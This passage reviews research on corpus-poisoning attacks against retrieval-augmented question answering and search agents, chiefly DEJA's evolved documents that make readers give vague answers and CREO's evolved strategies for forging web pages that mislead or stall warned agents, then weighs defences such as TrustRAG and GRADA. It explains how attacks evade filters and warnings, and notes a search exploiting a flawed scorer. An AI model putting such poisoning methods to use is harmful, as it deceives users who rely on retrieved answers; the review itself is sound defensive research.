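Wentao Zhang and colleagues drew 100 questions each from Natural Questions, FiQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. They excluded questions for which the system scored below 4.0 without an attack, which left 67 to 95 questions for each combination of retriever, reader and question set. The system normally retrieved five passages, but it retrieved six during attacks so that the planted document would not push out a true passage.

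The table gives the percentages of soft failures and refusals with the GTR-base retriever, averaged over three runs.

| Reader | Natural Questions | FiQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.3 / 1.0 | 98.5 / 0.0 | 79.9 / 13.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.2 / 1.9 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 82.1 / 14.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8 / 0.0 | 94.4 / 0.0 | 82.1 / 4.5 |

With Contriever, the soft-failure rates were between 85 and 98%, which is high for one planted document among five true passages. PoisonedRAG used five planted documents, which could fill every retrieval slot. But a soft failure is easier to cause than a chosen false answer, because the document only has to keep the reader from relying on the other passages, not lead it to a particular answer.

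FiQA's high rates also call for some caution because its questions ask for financial advice, where a careful reply often includes caveats and suggests consulting someone else. The exclusion rule removes questions that the reader already answered vaguely, but a small perturbation may be enough to make it evasive on the rest.

DEJA outperformed earlier attacks in 17 of 18 combinations. In the other, a planted instruction to be evasive did slightly better. Wentao Zhang and colleagues adapted the earlier attacks from other goals, and acknowledge that the results may not reflect those attacks' original capabilities. The jamming attack's percentages are consistent with a test on 100 questions rather than on the smaller filtered sets. That test apparently included questions that the system had already answered poorly, which could account for some of the attack's many refusals.

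### How much the evolution adds

The ablations used HotpotQA and Llama 2 7B. The percentages correspond to the following numbers of questions.

| Version | GTR-base, 78 questions | Contriever, 87 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full DEJA | 63 (80.77%) | 74 (85.06%) |
| Without feedback correction | 62 (79.49%) | 68 (78.16%) |
| Without evolution | 57 (73.08%) | 64 (73.56%) |
| Without the hook | 55 (70.51%) | 62 (71.26%) |
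| Without strategy selection | 53 (67.95%) | 66 (75.86%) |

With GTR-base, evolution added six questions out of 78, or 7.7 points. This difference is not very secure, because the full system's success rate in this setting varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The gain of ten questions with Contriever makes a real effect more likely. Evolution also brought the replies closer to the target of 3.0, reducing the average distance from 0.76 to 0.50 with GTR-base, but the search optimises this distance.

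As with DIGA, a good starting text mattered at least as much as the search. A single payload, written once with the chosen strategy and a hook, succeeded for 57 of the 78 questions (73%), and the search raised this to 81%. The adapted PoisonedRAG attack, which also has a language model write one evasive text without a search, averaged only 29.1% in the same setting, although differences in the writing instructions may explain part of that gap. On GTR-base, though not on Contriever, the version with the full search but no strategy selection did worse than the version without evolution.

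The version without evolution had only one attempt per question. Full DEJA could try dozens of payloads and keep the best, so some or all of its gain could come from having more attempts. If a newly written payload had a 10% chance of working on a question where the first one failed, at least one of twenty independent payloads would work 88% of the time, without any mutation or crossover. The paper lacks a control that writes as many payloads as DEJA tries, each independently, then scores them the same way and keeps the best.

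Recent experiments on evolving computer programs with language models show why this control matters. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks. Each new candidate took about six times as many tokens in evolutionary search as in independent sampling, because the model had to read earlier programs before writing the next one. When the methods used equal numbers of tokens, evolution led by at most 5% in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It led by 23 to 28% in the other three, which all involved the same geometry problem. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) also reports that sampling programs without selecting them by fitness can compete with much more complex systems.

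Whether evolution beats independent sampling depends on the task. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) used evolution to design what a learning agent observes and is rewarded for. On two grid-world tasks, the evolved designs succeeded 97% and 76% of the time, while 30 independent designs averaged 2.1% and 0.8%, and even the best of the 30 fell far short. DEJA's task looks more like the ones where sampling does well, since the first attempt usually succeeds.

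### The cost of an attack

With Llama 2 7B and GTR-base, DEJA's searches averaged 3.1 to 4.6 generations, depending on the question set. Wentao Zhang and colleagues report evaluating 5 to 10 payloads per generation, each requiring one reply from the reader and one score from the judge. This comes to roughly 15 to 46 evaluations per document, compared with about 5,000 queries for the jamming attack and 275 to 525 evaluations for a full GARAG run. Each document took 2 to 3.5 minutes and about 30,000 tokens.

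The attack needs fewer queries because a language model proposes readable arguments instead of random tokens. Wentao Zhang and colleagues point out that limiting queries per user would therefore do little to stop it. A bigger obstacle may be that an attacker who can test the system only by sending questions has to place each new version in the corpus and wait for it to be indexed before seeing its effect. The attacker can avoid this by running the search on a local copy, but the finished document must then also work on the target.

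### One score for both the search and the result

GPT-4.1 mini writes the documents and assigns the AUS, which both guides the search and determines whether an attack succeeded. This could inflate the success rate, because the search can find replies that the judge misjudges. Oved and colleagues found a case where the best program for scheduling transactions scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of the 300. Once the search had found this flaw in the scoring, programs that exploited it spread through the population by selection. A judge's random errors can have a similar effect, since a payload that gets a lucky score survives.

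Wentao Zhang and colleagues addressed this concern with two checks. In the first, four graduate students scored 50 replies from each question set without knowing which documents were part of an attack. They rated 91.8 to 96.5% of the replies as soft failures, and GPT-4.1 mini rated 90 to 96%. Their individual scores were also highly correlated, at about 0.8. The judge evidently applies the scoring guide much as people do. But the students used the same guide, so the check does not show whether ordinary users would find the replies useless or fail to notice anything odd.

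In the second check, four language models judged attacks on Natural Questions with Contriever and Llama 2 7B.

| Judge | Soft failures | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.8% | 4.7% |

GPT-4.1 mini gave the highest rate of soft failures, perhaps because the search had partly adapted to it, or perhaps only because it grades differently from the other judges. Four fifths of the cases counted as soft failures even under the strictest judge. The effect is therefore real, but the headline rates could be up to about ten points too high.

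The main result for this setting, also judged by GPT-4.1 mini, was 96.7%, almost six points above the rate in this check. Wentao Zhang and colleagues note that the figures may differ because they ran this check separately. The original scores may also be partly inflated by luck, since selection favours passages that happen to score well, and that advantage disappears when the judge scores new replies.

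### Proprietary and newer readers

Wentao Zhang and colleagues also tested three proprietary readers, all small models from 2024 and 2025. The first row of the table gives soft-failure rates for documents evolved against Llama 2 7B and reused unchanged. The second gives rates for documents evolved directly against each reader.

| Documents evolved against | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
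|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 67.0% | 71.4% | 47.3% |
| The reader itself | 76.5% | 94.0% | 58.1% |

Shafran and colleagues found that their blockers jammed larger and proprietary readers for at most 13% of the questions. DEJA probably transfers better because it uses plain English arguments, which any reader can process, rather than strings of odd tokens that exploit one model's quirks.

The transfer rates probably overstate the attack's effect, though. The percentages are consistent with excluding questions that the original reader, such as Llama 2 7B, had answered poorly, so the new reader may have given vague replies to some of the remaining questions even without an attack. In the direct tests, the percentages imply that the three readers were tested on 85, 67 and 62 questions. If each test began with 100 questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored below 4.0 on 38 of them before the attack.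 The counts also indicate that the transfer test used FiQA, the set on which DEJA does best.

Among newer open readers, Llama 3 8B was about as vulnerable as the older ones, with soft-failure rates of 79 to 100%. Two Qwen models did much better, with rates of 54% on Natural Questions and 44% on HotpotQA for Qwen2.5 7B, and 53% and 41% for Qwen3 4B. Wentao Zhang and colleagues stress that the attack still works on over 40% of the questions in every setting. But the drop from about 90% to 53% on Natural Questions shows that readers of similar size differ greatly in vulnerability, and that results for Llama 2 poorly predict those for other readers.

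### Filters, rewording and extra passages

DEJA's documents resisted the defences that had worked against jamming. Wentao Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity filtering by AUC, the probability that a random adversarial document has a higher perplexity than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.55 on Natural Questions and 0.76 on HotpotQA. On FiQA it was 0.20, because the adversarial documents were more predictable than real financial posts. A filter could flag unusually low perplexity instead, but it would also remove many well-written passages.

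Rewording the questions lowered the soft-failure rate only from 96.7% to 91.3% on Natural Questions, and by one to three points on the other two datasets. GARAG lost most of its effect in a similar test. Typing errors selected for one exact prompt may stop working when the prompt changes, but a written argument for doubt still applies to the reworded question.

Increasing the number of retrieved passages from four to ten raised DEJA's success rate from 96.7 to 98.9% with Llama 2 7B and from 85.6 to 92.2% with Mistral. Jamming became weaker in the corresponding test. DEJA may have become more effective because extra passages contain more small disagreements, which seem to confirm that the matter is uncertain. Longer contexts might also make replies vaguer without any attack, and the experiment did not control for this.

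Another test suggests such a control is needed. When Wentao Zhang and colleagues left the user's question out of the document, it reached the top five for only 71.0% of questions, yet 74.4% of replies counted as soft failures. The sixth passage in the attack tests may explain the difference. If it doesn't, some replies must have been vague even though the reader never saw the document. Replacing the adversarial document with a harmless one on the same subject would show how often this happens.

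### Methods that check the answer

The stronger defences check passages or replies for support. Self-RAG is a model trained to assess both the passages it retrieves and its own answers. Chain-of-Verification has the model write and answer questions that test its first draft, and citation checking compares the claims in a reply with the passages it cites. The table gives soft failures and refusals as percentages, with Contriever as the retriever.

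| Defence | Natural Questions | FiQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 / 0.0 | 95.2 / 0.0 | 82.0 / 4.2 |
| Self-RAG | 66.7 / 9.4 | 68.1 / 24.2 | 60.2 / 24.5 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 61.6 / 1.1 | 77.3 / 0.0 | 57.1 / 8.4 |
| Citation checking | 85.5 / 0.0 | 93.4 / 0.0 | 81.6 / 5.4 |

Self-RAG lowered soft failures by more than 20 percentage points on every dataset, but on FiQA and HotpotQA it mostly replaced them with refusals, which are no more useful to the person asking. Chain-of-Verification did better, raising the share of replies that were neither soft failures nor refusals from 9% to 37% on Natural Questions and from 14% to 35% on HotpotQA.

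Citation checking hardly helped. Wentao Zhang and colleagues explain that it flags unsupported claims, and the adversarial document supports a vague reply by stating that the answer is uncertain. A check would have to test whether the other passages justify that uncertainty.

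## CREO: evolving attack strategies against search agents that are warned

DEJA starts a new search for every question, because a document evolved for one question is of little use for another. CREO (Contrastive Rollout Evolutionary Optimization) instead evolves general strategies, which are short written descriptions of how to forge a misleading web page. A language model can then apply these strategies to questions the search never used. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CREO as an attack on search agents, which are language models that decide what to look up and when to stop. It also tests whether the attack still works when the agent is warned about the attacker's strategies.

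### An agent that searches repeatedly

Suppose a user asks whether the Forth Bridge or the Eiffel Tower opened first. A plain RAG system would search once, using the question itself, while a search agent might look up the bridge, read a few pages, look up the tower and then compare the dates. In Wang and colleagues' version, each search returns five results, and the agent is told to read at least the first three in full. The operator of a RAG system can often inspect and repair its corpus, but an agent's developer cannot do the same for the open web, as Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *SafeSearch*.

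An agent that searches repeatedly has more chances to encounter a forged page, but also to find evidence against it. Dong and colleagues inserted one unreliable page into the results of an agent's first search and did not alter later searches. With GPT-4.1 mini, the attack succeeded in 90.5% of tests when the agent had to answer from a single search, 77.8% when it could choose its own searches, and 57.4% when it followed a longer research procedure. Agents that choose their own searches often stop early. When the researchers forced such an agent to use its full search budget, the attack's success rate fell from 49.9% with three searches to 36.7% with nine. These rates are not comparable with CREO's because the tests covered advertising, bias and harmful instructions as well as false facts. They do show that further searching can protect an agent.

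### A population of strategies

Each strategy in CREO's population has three parts. The mechanism is text describing how to construct a forged page. The fitness is the share of 20 fixed training questions on which such pages either mislead the agent or make it refuse to answer. The profile records which types of question the strategy works on, such as comparing two dates, and which it doesn't. A language model writes the profile after a program replaces the names in the questions with placeholders, so that the profile describes types of question rather than particular people or places.

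If a strategy misleads the agent on six of the 20 questions and makes it refuse on five, its fitness is 11/20, or 0.55. With so few questions, the standard error is about 0.11, so a child that scores 0.60 may be no better than its parent.

The search creates its first strategies in round 0. A language model forges pages from a general instruction and attacks 20 training questions three times each. If all three attempts on a question fail, the model studies the failures and proposes a new approach. If the results are mixed, it extracts a general principle from the successes. The model then merges similar strategies, and the search discards any with a fitness of zero and keeps at most ten.

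The strategies then evolve for three rounds. In each round, a parent strategy attacks three sampled questions, and a language model receives the strategy, its profile and the traces, which record the agent's searches, reading and answers. Each trace is labelled as a success or failure, so the model can compare the two kinds to decide what to keep and what to change when it writes a child strategy. Wang and colleagues call combining traces from different questions "crossover", but the model works from only one parent, so by the usual definition this is only mutation.

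If each of ten strategies has one child, a round takes 10 × (3 + 20) = 230 runs of the agent, each with several searches. The 15 main experiments, including their final tests, used about 1.48 billion tokens. Afterwards, forging a page for a new question takes about 2,700 tokens, compared with about 30,000 for a DEJA document.

### Which strategies survive

A language model decides whether each child duplicates an existing strategy. Two strategies are duplicates only if they share both a method of deception and a type of target question. A duplicate replaces its parent only if it is fitter than the parent. A child that duplicates no existing strategy joins the population, replacing the least fit strategy if there are already ten.

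Under this rule, a new kind of strategy can replace a fitter one. If the weakest strategy has a fitness of 0.40 and the child has 0.05, the child still replaces it. Wang and colleagues prove that the best fitness within a category cannot fall when a child replaces a similar parent, but they assume that scoring a strategy twice gives the same result, and their proof does not cover replacements by dissimilar children.

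Old scores may also distort the selection. CREO ranks strategies by their "historical fitness", so a strategy scored against an unwarned agent may compete with a child scored against a warned one. In the final population that Wang and colleagues list, four of the ten strategies date from round 0. They take this as a sign of resilience, but those strategies could also have survived because they were scored on an easier test.

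The duplicate check keeps the population varied. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between strategies by Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. The average was 0.27 with the check and 0.58 without it. They don't report whether the more varied population produced more effective attacks.

### The warning, and the Evo and Sync conditions

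Wang and colleagues describe the contest as two nested optimisation problems. In simplified form, the defender looks for the knowledge K that makes the agent most accurate against the current strategies P, and the attacker looks for the strategies that most often compromise an agent with that knowledge:

K* = argmax over K of E[accuracy(K, P)]

P* = argmax over P of E[compromised(K*, P)]

Here, E is the average over questions. In practice, only the attacker searches. The defender updates the agent by adding a warning to its instructions. The warning describes the disclosed strategies and the questions they work on, and advises caution with pages that match. The defender does not test alternative warnings to find the most effective one.

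Each round has two tests. In the Evo condition, the attacker uses new strategies while the agent still has the previous round's warning. In the Sync condition, the warning describes the strategies now in use.

| Test | Attacker's strategies | Strategies described in the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 Evo | Round 1 | None |
| Round 1 Sync | Round 1 | Round 1 |
| Round 2 Evo | Round 2 | Round 1 |
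| Round 2 Sync | Round 2 | Round 2 |
| Round 3 Evo | Round 3 | Round 2 |
| Round 3 Sync | Round 3 | Round 3 |

Sync is a demanding test for the attacker, since a real operator would seldom have a complete description of the attacker's methods.

### What counts as success

A language model acting as judge gives each outcome one of four labels. "Direct adoption" means that the agent relied on the forged page as evidence. "Cognitive paralysis" means that the agent noticed a contradiction caused by the forged page and refused to answer. "Refuted" means that it openly rejected the page and answered correctly, and "neutral" that the page had no influence. The three measures follow from these labels:

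- Adversarial success rate (ASR) is the share of questions that end in direct adoption.
- Adversarial paralysis rate (APR) is the share that end in cognitive paralysis.
- Accuracy (Acc) is the share that the agent answers correctly without either of those labels.

A correct answer based on the forged page raises the attack success rate and lowers accuracy. The fitness function adds adoption and paralysis, so a false answer and a refusal count equally toward fitness.

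### Results on five models

Wang and colleagues used 100 test questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, datasets whose questions require facts from several documents. The agents ran on five models from 2025 and 2026: Qwen-Turbo, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.1.

The CREO paper compares its method with two attacks that do not evolve. FactSwap replaces the answer in genuine search results with another of the same type, such as a different date. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) made similar substitutions to create passages that conflict with what a model learned in training. AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), plants one document that covers every element of the question and supports the false answer with an institution's endorsement and a recent date. In AuthChain's original tests on ordinary RAG, the false answer appeared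 in 78 to 87% of replies, depending on the question set.

The table gives accuracy, ASR and APR, in that order, for two of the models on HotpotQA. The AuthChain results labeled Evo are presumably those without a warning about that attack, and those labeled Sync the ones with it.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88 / – / – | 92 / – / – |
| AuthChain, Evo | 37 / 55 / 8 | 66 / 28 / 2 |
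| AuthChain, Sync | 56 / 25 / 17 | 89 / 5 / 2 |
| CREO, round 1 Evo | 11 / 24 / 65 | 30 / 12 / 57 |
| CREO, round 1 Sync | 11 / 7 / 82 | 82 / 3 / 13 |
| CREO, round 3 Evo | 9 / 6 / 81 | 79 / 3 / 14 |
| CREO, round 3 Sync | 13 / 11 / 75 | 82 / 2 / 12 |

CREO lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 88% to 11% in round 1, although it made the agent adopt the forged page less than half as often as AuthChain did. The agent refused to answer 65% of the questions. When warned, the agent adopted the page on 7% of questions but refused to answer 82%, so its accuracy did not recover at all.

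GLM's accuracy also fell sharply at first, from 92% to 30%, but the round 1 warning brought it back to 82%, and two more rounds of evolution hardly changed that. The warning worked less well on the other question sets, where it raised GLM's accuracy from 9% to 57% and from 16% to 49%. Final accuracies of 13% and 82% on the same questions are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the attack's effectiveness is independent of the model.

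The averages over all 15 combinations of model and question set show the same pattern:

| Test | Accuracy | ASR | APR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.4 | – | – |
| FactSwap, Evo | 64.4 | 8.9 | 12.1 |
| FactSwap, Sync | 68.5 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| AuthChain, Evo | 41.1 | 51.1 | 4.7 |
| AuthChain, Sync | 55.7 | 23.9 | 13.6 |
| CREO, round 1 Evo | 19.9 | 26.7 | 47.9 |
| CREO, round 1 Sync | 32.8 | 17.3 | 44.5 |
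| CREO, round 2 Evo | 29.4 | 15.7 | 48.5 |
| CREO, round 2 Sync | 33.7 | 15.5 | 45.0 |
| CREO, round 3 Evo | 29.5 | 16.1 | 49.1 |
| CREO, round 3 Sync | 29.0 | 17.3 | 47.7 |

Wang and colleagues also write that CREO has a higher ASR than both baselines in most combinations from round 1, but their results contradict this. CREO's ASR was below AuthChain's in all 15 combinations in round 1 Evo, and was higher in only two in round 1 Sync. CREO's lead comes entirely from refusals.

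### Refusals that the instructions required

Wang and colleagues interpret paralysis as a contradiction that the agent lacks the ability to resolve. But the agent's instructions required it to refuse whenever documents clearly contradicted each other, and forbade it to judge which document was more credible. An agent that noticed a conflict between a forged page and a true one could comply only by refusing. Much of the APR may therefore measure how consistently a model follows this rule.

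The instructions also forbade the agent to use what it had learned in training. With no documents, Qwen3-Max answered 74% of the HotpotQA questions and 52% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly. In round 1 Evo, its accuracy on these sets fell to 20% and 5%. A search agent allowed to use its own knowledge to choose between conflicting pages would probably lose much less accuracy.

The rule may also explain why the warning helped GLM much more than DeepSeek. The warning advises the agent to be sceptical of suspicious pages and check them against others, which is hard to do without judging credibility. GLM apparently discounted many of the forged pages and answered, while DeepSeek continued to refuse.

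The rule can't explain everything, though. Assuming the AuthChain tests used the same instructions, as a fair comparison would require, AuthChain's documents usually persuaded the agent without making it report a conflict, while CREO's more often left the conflict visible. Several of CREO's strategies are designed to create contradictions, and the fitness function gives them full credit for doing so.

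CREO is the stronger attack for preventing answers, and AuthChain is stronger for getting a false page accepted. For the user, a refusal that correctly reports conflicting sources is usually less harmful than a confident false answer, and more informative than DEJA's vague replies. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, count only research reports that endorse the false conclusion, and by that standard CREO would look much weaker than AuthChain. Repeating the experiment with an agent that is allowed to weigh its sources would be a useful control, since it would show how many refusals remain.

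### How far the judge can be trusted

Wang and colleagues checked the judge on 100 traces, 25 for each label. Two people and two newer language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each agreed with it on 96 or 97 traces. Wang and colleagues examined the seven disputed cases and concluded that the judge had underestimated the attack's influence. The labels therefore seem consistent, and the main doubt is what a refusal under these instructions means.

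It is also unclear what the judge receives. Wang and colleagues say that it audits the agent's complete reasoning, but the instructions they print include only the question, the correct answer, the forged page and the agent's answer. If the judge receives nothing else, it would miss a forged page that diverted one of the agent's searches without visibly affecting the answer.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) uses fixed rules to record separately whether an agent saw a false claim, accepted it along the way, looked for independent evidence, recovered, and endorsed the claim in the end. Such records would separate CREO's neutral outcomes in which the agent never saw the forged page from those in which it saw the page and ignored it.

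### Whether later rounds strengthen the attack

Each round of evolution lowered accuracy by about four points against agents warned about the previous strategies. Round 1 Sync and round 2 Evo use the same warning, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 29.4% with the newer strategies. Round 2 Sync and round 3 Evo also share a warning, and accuracy fell from 33.7% to 29.5%. Average accuracy in the Evo results rose from 19.9% in round 1 to 29.5% in round 3, but this is a less fair comparison because the agent had no warning in round 1.

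In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave the agents the same warning, about the round 0 strategies, in every round. Accuracy was 5 to 10 points lower in round 3 than in round 1 in all seven combinations they tried. Without any warning, the round 3 strategies lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by only two points more than the round 1 strategies did, from 20 to 18% for Qwen3-Max and from 30 to 28% for GLM. Later rounds thus seem mainly to help the attacker get around a known warning.

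These gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues tested every pairing of strategies and warnings from the three rounds on HotpotQA with Qwen3-Max. The round 3 strategies did better than the round 1 strategies against all three warnings, by one, two and five points. But five of the nine pairings appear to repeat tests from the main experiment, and in four of those, accuracy differs from the first result by two to four points. The consistent direction of the gains across models is better evidence than any single comparison.

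### How much the evolution adds

The ablation compares three versions of CREO in round 1, when the agent has no warning. One keeps the round 0 strategies unchanged, and another mutates them without showing the model any traces. The table gives accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Version | Qwen-Turbo, HotpotQA | Qwen3-Max, HotpotQA | Kimi-K2.5, 2WikiMultihopQA | GLM-5.1, 2WikiMultihopQA |
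|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 | 92 | 70 | 74 |
| Round 0 strategies | 38 | 23 | 31 | 22 |
| Mutation without traces | 34 | 24 | 36 | 20 |
| Full CREO | 28 | 20 | 28 | 16 |

The round 0 strategies alone lowered accuracy by 39 to 69 points, and a round of full evolution lowered it by another 3 to 10. Mutation without traces strengthened the attack in two cases and weakened it in two, so the traces seem to make mutation more effective. The size of that benefit is uncertain, because GLM's accuracy under full CREO is 16% here but 9% in the main results for what should be the same setting. That 7-point difference is larger than the gap between full CREO and either of the other versions for GLM.

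The experiments lack an even simpler baseline, a page forged from the general instruction with no strategy. Wang and colleagues began the search with such pages but don't report how these pages performed on the test questions. Given the rule about contradictions, any plausible page with a wrong answer might cause many refusals. The experiments therefore don't show how much the strategies contribute or how much evolving them adds.

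Wang and colleagues also adapted three other methods for evolving or refining prompts and attack strategies, and tested them on HotpotQA with Qwen3-Max. In the Evo condition, these methods had an ASR of 14 to 16%, compared with 20% for CREO, a difference of four to six questions. AuthChain reached 47% in the same setting without evolution. The comparison omits the APR, which accounts for most of CREO's effect.

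### A forged page in every search

The experiments ran in a sandbox that extends DeepResearchGym. Ning, Coelho and colleagues (2025) built DeepResearchGym because commercial search services change over time, which makes results difficult to reproduce. CREO's version searches a fixed collection of 197 million web pages, and the same query always returns the same ranking. This makes it easier to attribute a change in the results to the attack, although the agent's choices can still vary.

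The sandbox keeps the forged page outside the collection. At every search, it computes the page's distance from the query, merges the page with the genuine results and returns the closest five. The page has to compete for a place, but the sandbox gives it an advantage that no real page would have by adding the query to the front of its text before computing its vector. The agent never sees this addition, whereas the question that PoisonedRAG pastes into its text for a similar boost stays visible. If the sandbox adds the agent's current query each time, the page gets this boost even in searches that the attacker could not have predicted. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the forged page reached the top five, with or without the added query.

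CREO's page competes in every search, unlike the single insertion that Dong and colleagues tested, which also removes much of the protection that an agent gets from searching again. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that further searches often dilute the effect of a single planted page, while an attacker who can add a coordinated entry to the results of every query does much better.

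The forged page can also carry the web address of an encyclopedia, news outlet or government body, where real attackers can seldom publish. The address may matter more than the page's exact position in the search results. Zhu and colleagues found that a source's apparent authority affected how often research agents adopted false conclusions, but its rank had little effect.

An attacker could more realistically use sites where anyone can post. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) studies this approach with 176 questions on 11 topics. Such sites supplied 17 to 23% of the URLs retrieved by three open research agents, which often returned to the same small set of pages. An attacker might therefore reach an agent without knowing its exact queries, but only by posting on an existing page. CREO's strategies have not been tested under that restriction.

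The results are also limited because Wang and colleagues switched off the extended reasoning that the models can do before answering, to make the traces easier to compare. Dong and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to be more robust to unreliable search results, so the accuracies for DeepSeek, GLM and the other recent models might differ with extended reasoning on.

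## Defences and whether they withstand a search

The warning in the CREO experiments changes only the agent's instructions. Operators can also control what enters the corpus, remove or demote suspicious passages after retrieval, train the reader on misleading passages, or combine answers that the reader draws from separate passages. Most published tests of these defences use passages that an attacker prepared without considering the defence. An evolutionary search could include the defence in its fitness function, so a defence that does well in these tests may still fail against such a search.

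### Controlling what enters the corpus

A passage that never reaches the index cannot mislead the model, however well a search has optimized it. An operator can restrict who adds documents, review changes, and record the source of each text so that they can delete everything from one contributor at once. These controls suit a company's internal manuals better than a system meant to read text from strangers. As Levi (2026) points out in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, anyone can add a document to an email assistant's corpus by sending an email.

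Operators can also filter the corpus automatically. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) groups all documents by the similarity of their vectors and discards those closest to the centre of each group, because adversarial texts for the same question often resemble one another. This is a reasonable defence against PoisonedRAG's five similar passages, but it may miss a single evolved passage, which has no similar adversarial texts around it. It could also discard genuine documents that repeat each other.

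### Looking for unusual output

Levi's detector measures how the retrieved passages affect a language model. For each of 100 HotpotQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B summarised up to ten sets of five genuine passages. Levi then replaced genuine passages with PoisonedRAG texts, one at a time, until the poisoned texts made up more than half of the set. An outlier test compared the new summaries with the clean ones on three measures: the model's uncertainty about its words, the summary's vector, and the activations in the model's last layer. The defender doesn't need to know which question the attacker has targeted.

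The detector missed 486 of 2,496 cases, or 19.5%. The uncertainty measure alone caught every case that the detector found, so the other two added nothing in this test. Levi had too few clean examples to measure false alarms properly. This is a serious gap because if one set in a thousand were adversarial and the detector flagged 5% of the clean ones, only about 1.6% of its alarms would be genuine. The grammar checker that Cho and colleagues tried had the same problem.

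Levi suggests that false passages stand out because they contradict genuine ones. GARAG's misspelled passages mostly don't contradict other passages, so they may be harder to detect. Levi lists GARAG among the attacks to test next.

### TrustRAG's clustering filter

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies a two-stage defence after retrieval. The first stage clusters the retrieved passages into two groups by their vectors and removes a group whose members are suspiciously alike. It also measures word overlap, to avoid discarding genuine passages grouped with a single adversarial one. In the second stage, the reader model generates text about the question from its internal knowledge, compares this with the remaining passages, discards those that conflict or seem irrelevant, and answers from the source it rates as more reliable.

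The table gives accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B. Here, ASR is the share of questions that the reader answers wrongly because of the adversarial passages.

| Defence | No attack | One adversarial passage | Highest poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 / – | 26 / 73 | 2 / 98 |
| First stage only | 65 / – | 43 / 50 | 67 / 6 |
| Both stages | 82 / – | 82 / 9 | 83 / 2 |

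The filter works well against many similar passages but still lets a single one mislead the reader on half of the questions. Zhou and colleagues designed it to keep lone passages, which cannot form a cluster, because removing them would also discard genuine evidence. Most of the protection against a single passage therefore comes from the second stage, which relies on the reader's knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of these questions correctly without retrieval, so the test gives little evidence of how well the defence works on questions that the reader cannot answer from memory.

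*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested TrustRAG on such questions using NeoQA, a question set about fictional content that no model could have learned in training. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with no attack.

| Measure | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without retrieval | 3.3% | 37.2% |
| Accuracy with retrieval and no defence | 29.1% | 49.1% |
| Accuracy with TrustRAG | 5.8% | 43.7% |
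| Retrieved passages that TrustRAG removed | 91.5% | 12.8% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed nearly all the evidence and with it nearly all the benefit of retrieval. Changing the filter's threshold left accuracy between 4.3% and 12.6%. Passages about the same fictional events may resemble each other as much as adversarial ones do.

Jung and colleagues also designed an attack with clustering filters in mind, which plants ten passages per question. Against TrustRAG, it succeeded for 9 to 29% of the questions, depending on the reader and question set, while PoisonedRAG succeeded for 6 to 14%. In one setting, replacing the attack's guided search with the same number of random changes lowered its success from 29.1% to 16.3%. Adapting to a property that the filter measures helps the attacker considerably.

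CorruptRAG, an earlier attack that plants one passage and doesn't try to evade clustering, succeeded against TrustRAG in 15 to 36% of cases and did better than CamoDocs in all nine combinations of reader and question set. This fits the filter's weakness against single passages, but that weakness can't be the whole explanation, because a planted instruction also uses one passage and succeeded in only 7 to 14% of cases.

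A much simpler filter, which removes any passage containing a near-copy of the user's question, kept the success rates of all three earlier attacks below 12%. When the attacks used a paraphrase of the question instead, a language model that looked for paraphrases kept their success rates at 6 to 8%. DEJA's documents and the jamming attack's blockers also include the question, so the simpler filter should catch them. DEJA could leave the question out, but its documents would then be retrieved less often.

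### GRADA's graph-based reranking

Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, rely on the observation that adversarial passages often resemble the question more than they resemble genuine passages. GRADA retrieves ten passages and links each pair with the weight

w_ij = max(sim(i, j) − α[sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0),

where sim is similarity, q is the question and α sets the penalty for resembling it. Suppose α is 0.3. Two genuine passages have a similarity of 0.6 to each other and 0.5 to the question, so their link has a weight of 0.6 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30. An adversarial passage has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.5 to each genuine passage, so its links have a weight of only 0.5 − 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.08. (The figures are invented.)

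Each passage then repeatedly shares its score with its neighbours in proportion to these weights, as in Google's PageRank algorithm. Well-connected passages rise in the ranking, and the reader model receives the top five.

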